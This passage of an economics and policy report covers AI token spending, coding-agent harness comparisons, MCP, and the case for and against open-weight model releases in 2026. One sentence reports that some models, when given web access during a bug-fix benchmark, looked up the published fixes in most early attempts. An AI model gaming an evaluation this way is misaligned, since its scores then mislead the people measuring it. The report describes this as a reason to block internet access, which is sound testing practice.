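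For most companies, the cheapest way to use a large open-weight model is probably to pay a host, because a host can spread the cost of idle hardware and staff over many customers. Running the model privately makes more sense for companies with heavy, steady traffic or data they can't send elsewhere.

### Why fewer open models reach production

The work of running a model also shows up in survey data. In May 2026, the research company SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers for Mozilla who were adding AI to their applications. In SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% of them used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of the open-model users had one in production, compared with 63% of the closed-model users.

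In Mozilla's report, the obstacle that developers named most often was infrastructure or computing cost (27%), followed by security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and deployment complexity (23%). Only 17% said that the models weren't good enough.

Still, developers may give up on open models because of operational problems rather than cost. Mozilla compared developers who had stopped using open models with those who had continued. Both groups mentioned cost and compliance about equally often, but they differed on operational problems.

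SlashData blames immature tools for the lower share of open-model users who reach production. Among professional developers, the share of closed-model users who are in production rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the share for open models only rises from 53% to 57%. If money or expertise were the problem, large enterprises should do much better with open models too. That inference is reasonable, but large enterprises may also prefer closed models for their contracts and security certificates. Free downloads probably also attract many experiments that nobody meant to put into production, which would widen the gap even if the tools were excellent.

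### Why bills rise while prices fall

Total spending on tokens rises when use grows faster than prices fall. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), a Fortune story, cites the consultancy Bain's estimate that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while use grew by 450%. That growth means 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price, so spending would have risen to 2.75 times its earlier level.

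In the same story, Rogelberg reports that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, but this is probably a misreading of an index from the data company Silicon Data. The claim comes from Slok (2026), whose *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* describes the index as a measure of total spending. According to Salas's *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, however, it tracks the average price per million tokens, weighted by how much customers spend on each model. If so, the doubling means that customers moved to more expensive models or paid more for the same ones, not that total spending doubled.

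Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year, as its staff used Claude Code more and more. It then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, which is still six to ten times the typical cost of Claude Code. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, puts that cost at $150 to $250 per developer per month, using Anthropic's figures.

Commentators, including Slok, often explain rising bills with the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. Price cuts alone raise spending only if a 1% cut increases use by more than 1%. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated that increase at just above 1%, using daily price differences between hosts of the same model. Some of it comes from customers switching hosts, which adds nothing to total use, so the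 market-wide increase must be smaller. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, also finds that overall demand responds little to price, although use of some very cheap models rose sharply.

Both studies measure use over a fairly short period, and a price cut may take years to have its full effect, as companies build new products around cheaper models. Better models also seem to increase demand even without a price cut, because people give them longer jobs. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the average request from a coding agent grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. The study couldn't establish that the fall in quality-adjusted prices over the same period caused this growth, but it did find that more capable versions attracted larger requests.

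Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. If that continues, sellers will have little reason to cut prices quickly, and some may raise them, as DeepSeek did in August.

### Which work becomes worth automating?

Cheaper attempts matter most for small tasks. Suppose a task takes five minutes of a person's time, worth $10, and checking the agent's work costs $1. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time saves money on average if an attempt costs less than $8, so it is clearly worth using at $0.28 an attempt but not at $15.

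Cheap agents can also do work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as reading every customer complaint or testing every small change to a program. An agent is worth using for this work when the value of the result, B, multiplied by the chance of success, p, exceeds the cost of an attempt plus the cost of checking it, a + v. If a finished result is worth $2, the agent succeeds 70% of the time and an automatic check costs 5 cents, the agent is worth using as long as each attempt costs less than $1.35. This kind of work could increase use enormously because it isn't limited by the amount of work people already do.

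Demand stops responding to price where checking an agent's work costs more than the work it saves, because even a free attempt then loses money, as it would have with GPT-4o on GDPval. Demand may also stop responding where a cheaper model is good enough. The average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell by 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to $0.68, according to data from the spending platform Ramp reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). Part of the fall came from customers choosing cheaper models. Frontier models' share of use dropped from 53% in early August to 45% by September as companies steered their staff towards mid-range ones. The top 1% of spenders also cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, to about $7,200 a month, though a single month's fall could be seasonal.

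OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in September that she would like business customers to pay only for completed work. This would spare them the cost of failed attempts, but in the first example those account for only $3 of the $59 total for the $15 agent. The customer would still pay to have the work checked and to have a person redo the failures.

Checking also limits how much work a person can get out of agents. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes per check, a person can review about four deliverables in an eight-hour day. Producing one without an agent takes 404 minutes. Even if agents were free and never failed, a person who checked everything could deliver only 3.7 times as much work as before.

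## Are harnesses and the other layers around the model becoming interchangeable?

Much of the software around a model is becoming interchangeable. Hosting open weights was already close to a commodity, and tool connections now follow one shared standard. Free harnesses complete about as many tasks as the ones Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. But harnesses still differ in how many tokens they use, and a company that switches harnesses may have to rebuild the permissions, sign-on and records it set up around the old one.

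### How a tool call travels

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a standard for connecting harnesses to tools. Without a standard, connecting ten harnesses to 1,000 tools could take 10,000 separate connectors. MCP reduces that to 1,010 implementations, because each harness and each tool needs to support it only once.

Suppose the agent fixing the 29 February bug needs to search the company's bug tracker. The harness reaches the tracker through a small program called an MCP server. The harness first requests a list of the server's tools and passes each tool's name, description and accepted inputs to the model. When the model calls the search tool with "29 February", the harness checks its permission rules and sends the server a web request containing the tool's name and the search words. The server runs the search and returns the results, which the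 harness adds to the conversation.

The company can replace the model or the harness without changing the server. But MCP doesn't make the tools equivalent. Two bug trackers can both support it and return very different results.

The project's announcement of its July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes a large change to the design. Previously, a harness and a server opened a session with a handshake, and the server had to store that session to handle later requests. Now every request carries all the information the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer. If a tool needs the user's confirmation, for example before deleting data, the server returns a question and the harness repeats the request with the answer. Developers whose code relied on sessions have to rewrite it, but the maintainers promise to keep other outdated features working for at least twelve months.

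Use of the Model Context Protocol has grown quickly. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported over 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript development kits. By July 2026 the figure for the four main languages was close to half a billion. The second figure covers more languages, and neither is a count of users, because automated systems download the same package many times. A better sign of acceptance is that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all adopted a rival's protocol.

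Anthropic gave up ownership of MCP in December 2025 by donating the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for the file that holds a project's instructions for coding agents, and Block contributed its open-source agent, goose. MCP's maintainers kept their existing decision-making process.

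According to The Stack, eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and approval of new projects. A small harness maker can use MCP without paying, but it won't have that influence. Still, no single seller can now easily change the protocol to suit its own products, which is the main thing a customer needs from a standard.

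### What a harness does besides run the loop

Most of the engineering in a harness goes into the parts around its basic loop of model calls and tool use. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness from scratch so that they could change one part at a time.

Context management keeps a growing conversation within the amount of text the model can accept. In the fullest version that Fan and colleagues tested, the harness replaces bulky old tool results with short placeholders once the conversation passes a lower limit. If the conversation still exceeds a higher limit, the model summarises the oldest part. The original task and the latest turns stay word for word. The harness also stores the removed text for the model to retrieve, but the models rarely retrieved it, and accuracy didn't improve.

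Permissions determine what the agent may do. This harness blocks access to files outside the project, prevents the agent from overwriting a file it hasn't read, and sorts each action into allow, ask or deny. Anomaly's *opencode* describes two modes in OpenCode, the company's open-source harness. The "plan" mode blocks file edits by default and asks before running commands, while the "build" mode has full access.

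A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, that limits the damage when a permission rule fails. It doesn't have to come from the harness maker. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) switched off the makers' approval and sandboxing systems and ran every agent in a separate virtual machine, which also recorded everything the agent did.

### Free alternatives to Claude Code

Anyone can copy, change and resell three of the four harnesses below:

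| Harness | Maker | Licence | Intended models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | All rights reserved | Claude |
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | Apache 2.0 | OpenAI's models |
| OpenCode | Anomaly | MIT | Any |
| DeepSeek Harness | DeepSeek | MIT | Any, through plugins |

Claude Code is the exception. Its licence file reserves all rights and refers users to Anthropic's commercial terms, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Claude Code Source on GitHub*. But in March 2026 Anthropic uploaded the original source to a public software registry, apparently by mistake, Fortune (2026) reported.

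DeepSeek released its harness to developers in August 2026. TechNode's *Against Claude Cowork, DeepSeek opens its open-source Harness to developers* (2026) presents it as a rival to Claude Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products. DeepSeek says the model, loop, sandbox and storage are all plugins that developers can swap by changing the configuration. By October the harness had a desktop app for office work as well as coding, but it was still a preview.

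The free harnesses have a lot of users. OpenAI reported more than 5 million weekly users of Codex in June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026), and about a fifth of them were knowledge workers. Panto's *Codex AI Statistics 2026* puts the figure at 7 to 8 million by mid-July, after OpenAI merged Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app. In June, 7.5 million developers used OpenCode, according to Amplifying's *OpenCode*. These figures don't show which harness is more popular, because the Codex figures are weekly while OpenCode's is monthly, and the Codex figures probably include its app and cloud versions as well as the open-source program.

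### The same model in three harnesses

Some published results suggest that a good harness makes a model perform much better. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites two studies in which switching harnesses while keeping the model fixed changed scores by as much as 24 and 27 points. But most such comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once, so part of the difference could be chance. When another study ran the same model and harness ten times, the scores differed by up to 6 points.

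A harness can also score low because it is poorly connected to the benchmark. In the study with the 27-point range, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one.

Liu and Han therefore compared the effect of switching harnesses with that of rerunning the same model and harness. They tested seven models on bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, using Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness whose only tool is a command line. They blocked internet access because in early runs DeepSeek's and Qwen's models had looked up the published fix in 71% of attempts. Comparisons that allow web access may partly reward whichever harness is better at finding the answer online.

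On the 45 hardest tasks, each harness came top for some models. The table shows the average number of tasks solved for the six models with no missing attempts:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10.5 | 14 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20.5 | 19 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 22 | 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 23.5 | 25 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27 |
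| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37 | 38 |

The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of harness. Within Claude Code, the score rose from 10.5 tasks with the weakest model to over 36 with the strongest, whereas switching harnesses changed a model's average by at most 6.5 tasks.

The same pattern holds for individual tasks. Rerunning the same model and harness switched the outcome between pass and fail on 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the harness also switched 13%, and changing the model switched 26%. Agents edited much the same files in a different harness as they did in a rerun.

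A larger set of 445 tasks gave more precise estimates for four of the models. Averaged over those four, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart (90% confidence interval −0.9 to +1.2). Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of standing instructions and tool definitions with every call, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800, so most of that text seems to have little effect on how many bugs get fixed.

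The one large exception was Qwen3.8-27B, with which OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. Part of the cause was a limit on response length. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode stopped. This ended 34 attempts, nearly all of them in failure. On the 73 tasks where this had happened, a higher limit raised the number of successful attempts from 86 to 99 out of 146. That gain would add only about 1.5 points over the whole set, so OpenCode may have had other problems with this model.

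Z.ai claims a 2.4-point advantage over Claude Code for its own harness, but Liu and Han calculate that one run of 445 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. With 45 tasks, a 13-point difference would go undetected half the time.

But an effect too small to detect can still be worth money. If each task would cost $120 of an engineer's time, raising the success rate by two percentage points is worth $2.40 per attempt, more than four times the 58 cents that the thirty-call bug fix cost. A company with a lot of identical work could have good reason to test harnesses on its own tasks, although it would need hundreds of them to learn anything.

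### Differences in cost

Harnesses differ more clearly in how many tokens they use, and the ranking again depends on the model. The cost of an attempt varied by 8% between harnesses with Claude Opus 5.5, but with GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode (4.28 yuan per solved task, compared with 1.36).

Claude Code has long instructions and keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, which explains much of that gap. But the harness with the shortest instructions doesn't always use the fewest tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three because it took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104, and every step resends the conversation.

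For expensive work, a fourfold difference in cost can be trivial. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost about 1.4 yuan, or roughly 20 cents, more per attempt than OpenCode. It also succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts, compared with OpenCode's 36. That difference could easily be luck, but if it were real, it would be worth over $6 per attempt on tasks worth $120 each. The extra cost matters more for cheap work done in bulk, where an attempt may have to cost less than a dollar or two to be worthwhile.

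### Do developers' own harnesses have an advantage?

There is only weak evidence that a developer's own model and harness work better together than any other combination. They might, because the developer can train the model inside that harness.

In February 2026, METR (2026) compared Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with the general-purpose harnesses it uses to measure time horizons. With Claude Opus 4.5, it compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop. With GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe, in which one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. METR then resampled its results many times to see which harness produced the longer time horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

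METR had chosen the general harness that seemed to suit each model better, which slightly favours its own software. Claude Code and Codex are also designed mainly for people who check in as the agent works, but nobody does that in METR's tests. GPT-5 sometimes ended a task in Codex by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond. METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, but the result barely changed.

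Arjmandi ran a similar comparison with newer models on 80 private tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of them in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, a neutral open-source one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the confidence intervals are wide enough to allow a 7-point advantage for either maker's harness.

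The average for Opus 4.8 may hide a difference between task types. Anthropic's harness scored 9 points lower than deepagents on 61 tasks from real software projects and 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data, so confirming it would take a new experiment. Deepagents also seemed to cost more per solved task than the developers' own harnesses, 1.3 to 1.6 times as much with Opus and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5, although missing billing records make the Opus result uncertain.

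Liu and Han also found no clear advantage to running a model in its own developer's harness. Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than in other harnesses on the hardest tasks, and its gain of about 2 points from Claude Code on the larger set wasn't significant. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hardest tasks in DeepSeek's harness, about the same as in the others.

Training on one harness can make a model dependent on it. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. The leading developers have probably avoided this by training on a wider variety of tools, but a company that fine-tunes a small open-weight model on its own agent's records could easily run into it.

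### Does the harness matter less as models improve?

A harness partly makes up for a model's weaknesses, so better models should need less of it. Fan and colleagues tested this in 176 combinations of models, tasks and settings, using three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and one Mistral model. Keeping an explicit plan helped weaker models solve more tasks. For stronger models, it mainly saved money by cutting repeated checks after the work was done. Special tools for reading and editing files helped models that were poor at using a command line. The other models worked well with the command line alone, and cost less to run that way.

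Context management still helped when space was short. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens and had the harness shorten old tool results and respond when the agent got stuck. Bugs fixed rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. That gain of 17 percentage points is slightly larger than the biggest difference between harnesses in Liu and Han's study, 14 points. But hosts of Kimi K3 accept at least 205,000 tokens, so the result matters most to people running small models on their own computers.

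Liu and Han's changes to Claude Code are the clearest sign that strong models need less help from their harness. They removed its file-editing tools, then its command line, and then went back to a release from a year earlier. Claude Opus 5 usually solved about 35 of the 45 tasks, and its score changed by at most one task in each case. They also cite a study that tested the same model on 35 consecutive releases of one harness and found no significant improvement, although token use nearly doubled.

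On the 445-task set, the difference between the best and worst harness also looks smaller for stronger models:

| Model | Best harness | Worst harness | Gap in points | Ratio of odds of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5% | 66.6% | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | 9.2 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.6% | 81.8% | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.1% | 2.0 | 1.4 |

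However, Opus 5.5 solved so many of the tasks (391 of them in all three harnesses) that there was little room for a gap between harnesses. When the gap is measured by the odds of success, it shows no clear trend. The harness probably matters less for frontier models on ordinary bug fixes, but these tests are too easy to show that this also holds for work that takes days.

When two models are close, the choice of harness can change which one looks better. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment with three models and three harnesses in which changing the harness reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons. If the models were equally good, chance alone would reverse about half of the comparisons.

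### Where the lasting value might be

If models become interchangeable, the company that owns the harness could end up with the customers. People learn one program and build their routines around it, and its owner would send the work to whichever model is cheapest. Anomaly is betting on something like this. It predicts on its OpenCode page that the gaps between models will close and prices will drop, which would make a harness that works with any provider more valuable.

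The opposing view is that better models make much of the harness unnecessary. Developers add plans, special tools and elaborate instructions because models make mistakes, and remove them when the models no longer make those mistakes. Permissions, a sandbox and a record of what the agent did would remain, because a company would want them even with a perfect model.

The experiments support the second view on performance. A very simple harness does about as well as Claude Code, and METR found no advantage for Claude Code a month before its source leaked, so competitors probably gained little from reading the code. But the first view can still be right even if harnesses don't make agents better, as long as customers find it inconvenient to leave, which no benchmark measures.

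The growth of Codex is some evidence that people aren't very attached to their harnesses. According to Panto, Codex had fewer than a million weekly users in February 2026 and at least seven million by mid-July. Many of those users must have been new to coding agents, though, and putting Codex inside the ChatGPT app would have raised the number even if nobody had switched from a rival harness.

Permissions, sandboxes and records will probably last, but their code won't give anyone much pricing power. Fan and colleagues wrote their own permission layer for a research project. DeepSeek gives away a session log that records all of the model's input and lets a user replay or branch any run. It is harder to replace what a company puts into these systems, such as its rules about who may approve what and years of records that auditors may ask for.

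### What still makes switching expensive

Losing a prompt cache costs little, about 10 cents in the middle of the thirty-call bug fix, and a company that waits until a job is finished before switching avoids most of that.

Subscriptions can create a stronger tie. OpenAI's *codex* recommends signing in with a ChatGPT plan, and says that using an API key takes extra setup. Suppose a $100 monthly plan covers work that would cost $200 through the API, but can be used only in the seller's own harness. Users who switched to a free rival harness and paid API prices would spend $100 more a month, so the rival would have to be worth that much more to them. Customers would then be staying for the discount on the model rather than for the harness.

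For large companies, the main obstacle to switching is probably the work of connecting their own systems. MCP removes much of this work, because the same server can work with Claude, ChatGPT or an open-source harness. But each seller adds its own features. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a directory of over 950 connectors, up from 75 in December 2025. Administrators can approve a connector once for a whole workforce through the company's existing sign-on system. A trial feature also lets Claude use tools inside a private network without exposing them to the internet.

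The approval system uses an official extension to MCP, so other harnesses can offer it. Instructions in AGENTS.md files also move easily. The private-network feature belongs to Claude, so a company that relied on it would need to find or build a replacement if it switched. An agent product's memories of its users are harder to move, because MCP covers connections to tools and has no standard format for memories.

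Managed agent services could make it hard for customers to leave in a similar way. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore runs MCP servers for customers, so they don't have to manage the machines. Microsoft's Foundry puts a company's tools behind a single MCP address and handles identity, governance and monitoring in one place. A company that leaves can take its MCP servers with it, but would probably have to recreate the access rules and monitoring, which is more work the more agents it has.

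### The sale of Cursor

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, was one of the most prominent independent companies in this layer until SpaceX bought it. The two companies began training models together in April 2026. In June SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in shares, as Dina reported in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (2026). The sale closed on 14 August.

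The $60 billion price suggests that harnesses are worth something. But SpaceX also got Cursor's customers and a team with experience of training models, and it paid in its own shares days after a record stock-market launch. Cursor (2026) explains the sale almost entirely in terms of models. The company wanted SpaceX's computing power to build "stronger models that are also more economical to run". That suggests Cursor didn't expect to do as well by building only the software around other companies' models. SpaceX also has an obvious reason to steer Cursor's users towards its own model, Grok.

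Anomaly, by contrast, offers OpenCode for free and sells access to models through it, including a $10-a-month plan. Users can bring their own model instead, so Anomaly has to compete with every other host on price and reliability.

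## Will strong models go on being released openly?

Anomaly gives away a harness and sells access to models. Developers of open-weight models give away the models themselves, which cost far more to make. Most of these developers also have something else to sell, but their reasons for releasing models openly may weaken as the models get better.

### What a developer gains by publishing weights

Alibaba publishes Qwen models and charges companies to run them on its cloud. Other hosts can sell the same models, but some customers will go to the company that made them. Amazon hosts many developers' models, so it can earn money whether customers choose its own Ergo or a rival. Nvidia gains from almost any open-weight model, because the people who run it need chips.

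Releasing a model openly also costs a trailing developer less than it would cost the leader. A closed model several months behind the frontier is hard to sell at a frontier price, so its developer gives up only a modest income by publishing the weights. In return, it reaches customers who would not otherwise have tried the model. For example, a European bank may refuse to send documents to servers in Beijing but be willing to run Kimi on its own machines.

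Other developers then build on the model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face had counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen by August 2026, though that doesn't show how many are used.

Moonshot probably also releases its models because it is short of hardware. In November it was the slowest of eleven hosts of Kimi K3 and had the most failed requests. Other hosts can serve customers that Moonshot can't, and K3's licence requires the larger hosts, those above a revenue threshold, to negotiate with Moonshot. Open releases also let researchers show outsiders what they have built, which may help Moonshot hire even though it can't match American pay.

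Chinese developers also have political support. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". But Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's next point was about security and control, and argues that China hasn't decided how to balance these with openness.

The commercial reasons for releasing models openly get weaker as a follower catches up. K3.1 Pro launched at the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so Moonshot apparently thinks it can charge close to frontier prices. That means it could now lose more income to each rival that hosts its models. Investors may also want a return. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

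### An economic model of openness

Xu and colleagues use a two-period economic model to work out when openness is profitable. An incumbent developer sells access to its AI model to a deployer, a company that adapts it into an application. In the second period, an entrant offers a rival AI model of equal quality. Openness covers everything that makes an AI model easier to inspect and adapt, including its weights, documentation, tools and licence terms.

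The deployer chooses how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model. Use of the application rises in step with that effort, and each unit of use earns the deployer θ and costs it a fee of w. Its profit is therefore

(θ − w) × Q − c × Q² / (1 + η)

where c sets how expensive adaptation is. The best choice of effort is Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c, so both a lower fee and more openness lead to more use.

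In the second period, the deployer can stay or switch. What the incumbent has published makes the rival's model easier to adapt too, because the deployer can reuse some of the same tools and configurations. This divides the cost of adapting the rival's model by 1 + η. Experience with the incumbent's model divides the cost of staying by 1 + kQ, where k measures how much the deployer learns that is useful only for that model. Both developers charge the same low fee in this period and open their models fully, so the deployer stays if

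k × Q ≥ η

The incumbent can meet this condition by publishing less or by charging less at first, which increases Q. Xu and colleagues find that one of three strategies is best, depending on k. The table applies their formulas to one of their illustrative cases (θ = 5, c = 1, a fee of either 0.5 or 2.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5):

| k | Best strategy | First fee | Openness | Incumbent's total profit |
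| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 7.8 |
| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | 8.1 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 9.0 |

The incumbent's openness falls and then rises as k, the degree to which a deployer's experience is specific to one model, increases. When k is low, the incumbent would have to hide so much to keep the deployer that it does better by opening fully, charging a high fee and letting the deployer leave ("Harvest"). At a middling k, the deployer is worth keeping, so the incumbent restricts openness ("Defend"). When k is high, a low fee encourages so much use that experience alone is nearly enough to keep the deployer, and the incumbent can be open again ("Dominate").

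A law that requires full openness can backfire in the last case. The incumbent can no longer keep the deployer, so it stops offering the low fee. At k = 0.25, the deployer's first-period effort drops from 5.1 to 3.1, but easier switching raises its second-period effort from 12.9 to 14.1, and total welfare still goes up. Welfare falls only if k is above about 0.257, and the model's assumptions stop holding at 0.267. With these numbers, this "openness trap" covers less than 4% of the range, and it can disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to other models.

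The model leaves out the most immediate cost of publishing weights. In it, the incumbent alone sets the price of using its AI model, as Alibaba does on its own cloud. Once the weights are public, other hosts can undercut that price, as they did with Kimi K2.5, so it is difficult in practice to open fully and still charge a high fee. A revenue gate restores some of the incumbent's control. The model also does little to explain why followers publish. Its entrant opens fully because there is no third period in which a new rival could benefit, whereas Moonshot has to expect new rivals.

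Still, k is a useful way to think about lock-in. Strong models do about equally well in different harnesses, and MCP servers work with all of them, both of which suggest k is low. But many companies stayed with old models after better versions appeared, so k probably isn't zero.

### Who opened and who closed in 2026

Meta changed course most visibly. It published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark only through its own apps and an API. It hasn't stopped publishing weights altogether. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) links to Meta's open model Muse Glimmer as an example of one small enough for a personal device. OpenAI now offers both open and closed models too, having added the open-weight gpt-oss models to its closed ones in August 2025. Alibaba also publishes some Qwen models and keeps others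 closed.

Moonshot, Thinking Machines Lab and Amazon, by contrast, released large models openly. Amazon and Thinking Machines are behind the frontier and have little to lose by doing so. Moonshot has more to lose because it has come closest to the closed developers, but it still publishes its best model.

Moonshot still limits its open releases. It sold Kimi K3 through its API for 11 days before the scheduled release of the weights, and K3.1 Pro for 12, so it was the only seller when interest was highest. K3's licence restricts large hosts, and Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro before publishing it. DeepSeek's MIT licence is much looser, letting anyone sell access to its models. If commercial pressure grows, longer delays and stricter licences seem more likely at first than a complete end to open releases.

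A shortage of chips may also slow releases, because even a developer that favours openness would have less to publish. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November 2026, may not appear until 2027 because of American limits on computing outside China.

### The lag as time to prepare

The safety argument for withholding weights is that nobody can recall them once they are published or monitor what people do with them. If a closed model reaches a dangerous ability first, defenders have until an open model matches it to prepare for unsupervised use.

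For hacking, AISI's July estimate was four to seven months. Suppose a new closed model reveals a large number of software flaws, and owners fix half of the machines still vulnerable each month. About 6% of the affected machines remain exposed after four months, and fewer than 1% after seven. The three extra months cut the number of targets by a factor of eight, so even a modest delay could be valuable. Real patching is less regular, and some old equipment never gets fixed.

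The best measure of defenders' head start is the forward-looking lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a given closed one. For Claude Fable 5 it was up to 148 days. But defenders benefit only if they can use the closed model during that time. If its safeguards also block legitimate security work, they lose part of their head start.

Supporters of open weights reply that publication has its own safety benefits. A security team can run an open-weight model itself, without sending a list of its company's weaknesses to a supplier. Researchers can study a model's internals and repeat an experiment on the same version years later. Ivanov's comparison of how well 19 base models predict text, for example, required access to base models, which closed developers rarely offer. Open weights also protect customers if a supplier raises its prices or withdraws a model.

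Whether these benefits outweigh the risks depends largely on how much more capable a new release is than the models anyone can already download. After Kimi K3, another open-weight model of about the same ability adds competition and few new dangers. The first open-weight model that can reliably complete an attack on a well-defended network would give criminals a new capability. The argument for delay is therefore strongest for the few releases that advance the open-weight frontier, which are also the ones users want most.

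### Staged release and testing

As a middle course, a developer can release a model in stages, first through an API it can monitor, then publishing the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Moonshot's 12-day interval between the two steps resembles this approach, but it was too short for much outside testing. AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro on 8 December, 34 days after the weights came out. For outside tests to influence that release, Moonshot would have had to wait longer or give the testers earlier access.

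A developer could instead show its model to a regulator in confidence. Xu and colleagues note that this need not help competitors the way publication does, though they don't claim it leads to better results overall. A developer could also remove dangerous material from the training data, which still has some effect after people download the model. But the removed knowledge can be useful for defence, and users can train a published model further.

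Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, because otherwise developers around the world will build on Chinese ones. This could improve the models that ordinary companies use. It would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, since a criminal can download a less safe model instead.

### The debate in Washington

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 revived an argument within the Trump administration about Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, says officials were considering limits on government purchasing, cybersecurity warnings and other ways to discourage companies from using Chinese models, rather than an outright ban. In 2025 the Commerce Department had examined the stronger measure of putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List. According to the summary, this would have barred Americans from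 accessing their technology without a licence. But the list mainly restricts exports to the listed organisations, so it isn't clear how it would stop anyone from downloading their models.

On 24 July, a group of technology companies published an open letter defending open weights. Prior (2026), in *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI*, counts 25 companies and says they argued that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem. They also warned that restrictions could weaken competition and push more users towards Chinese systems, according to Chow (2026) in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*. Xu and colleagues add that the companies said open weights help customers avoid lock-in and keep control of the knowledge they build.

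The companies had commercial interests in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and many American businesses save money by using open weights. Meta signed even though it had kept Muse Spark closed three months earlier, which suggests that it wanted to keep the option of releasing future models openly.

No ban had followed by 15 October. The newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no Entity List action over distillation and no comprehensive federal policy on it. Washington was relying instead on purchasing restrictions, support for American open-weight models and the closed developers' own defences against distillation. The Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed making companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald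 Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A disclosure rule might deter companies that worry about their reputation, but they would still have access to the models.

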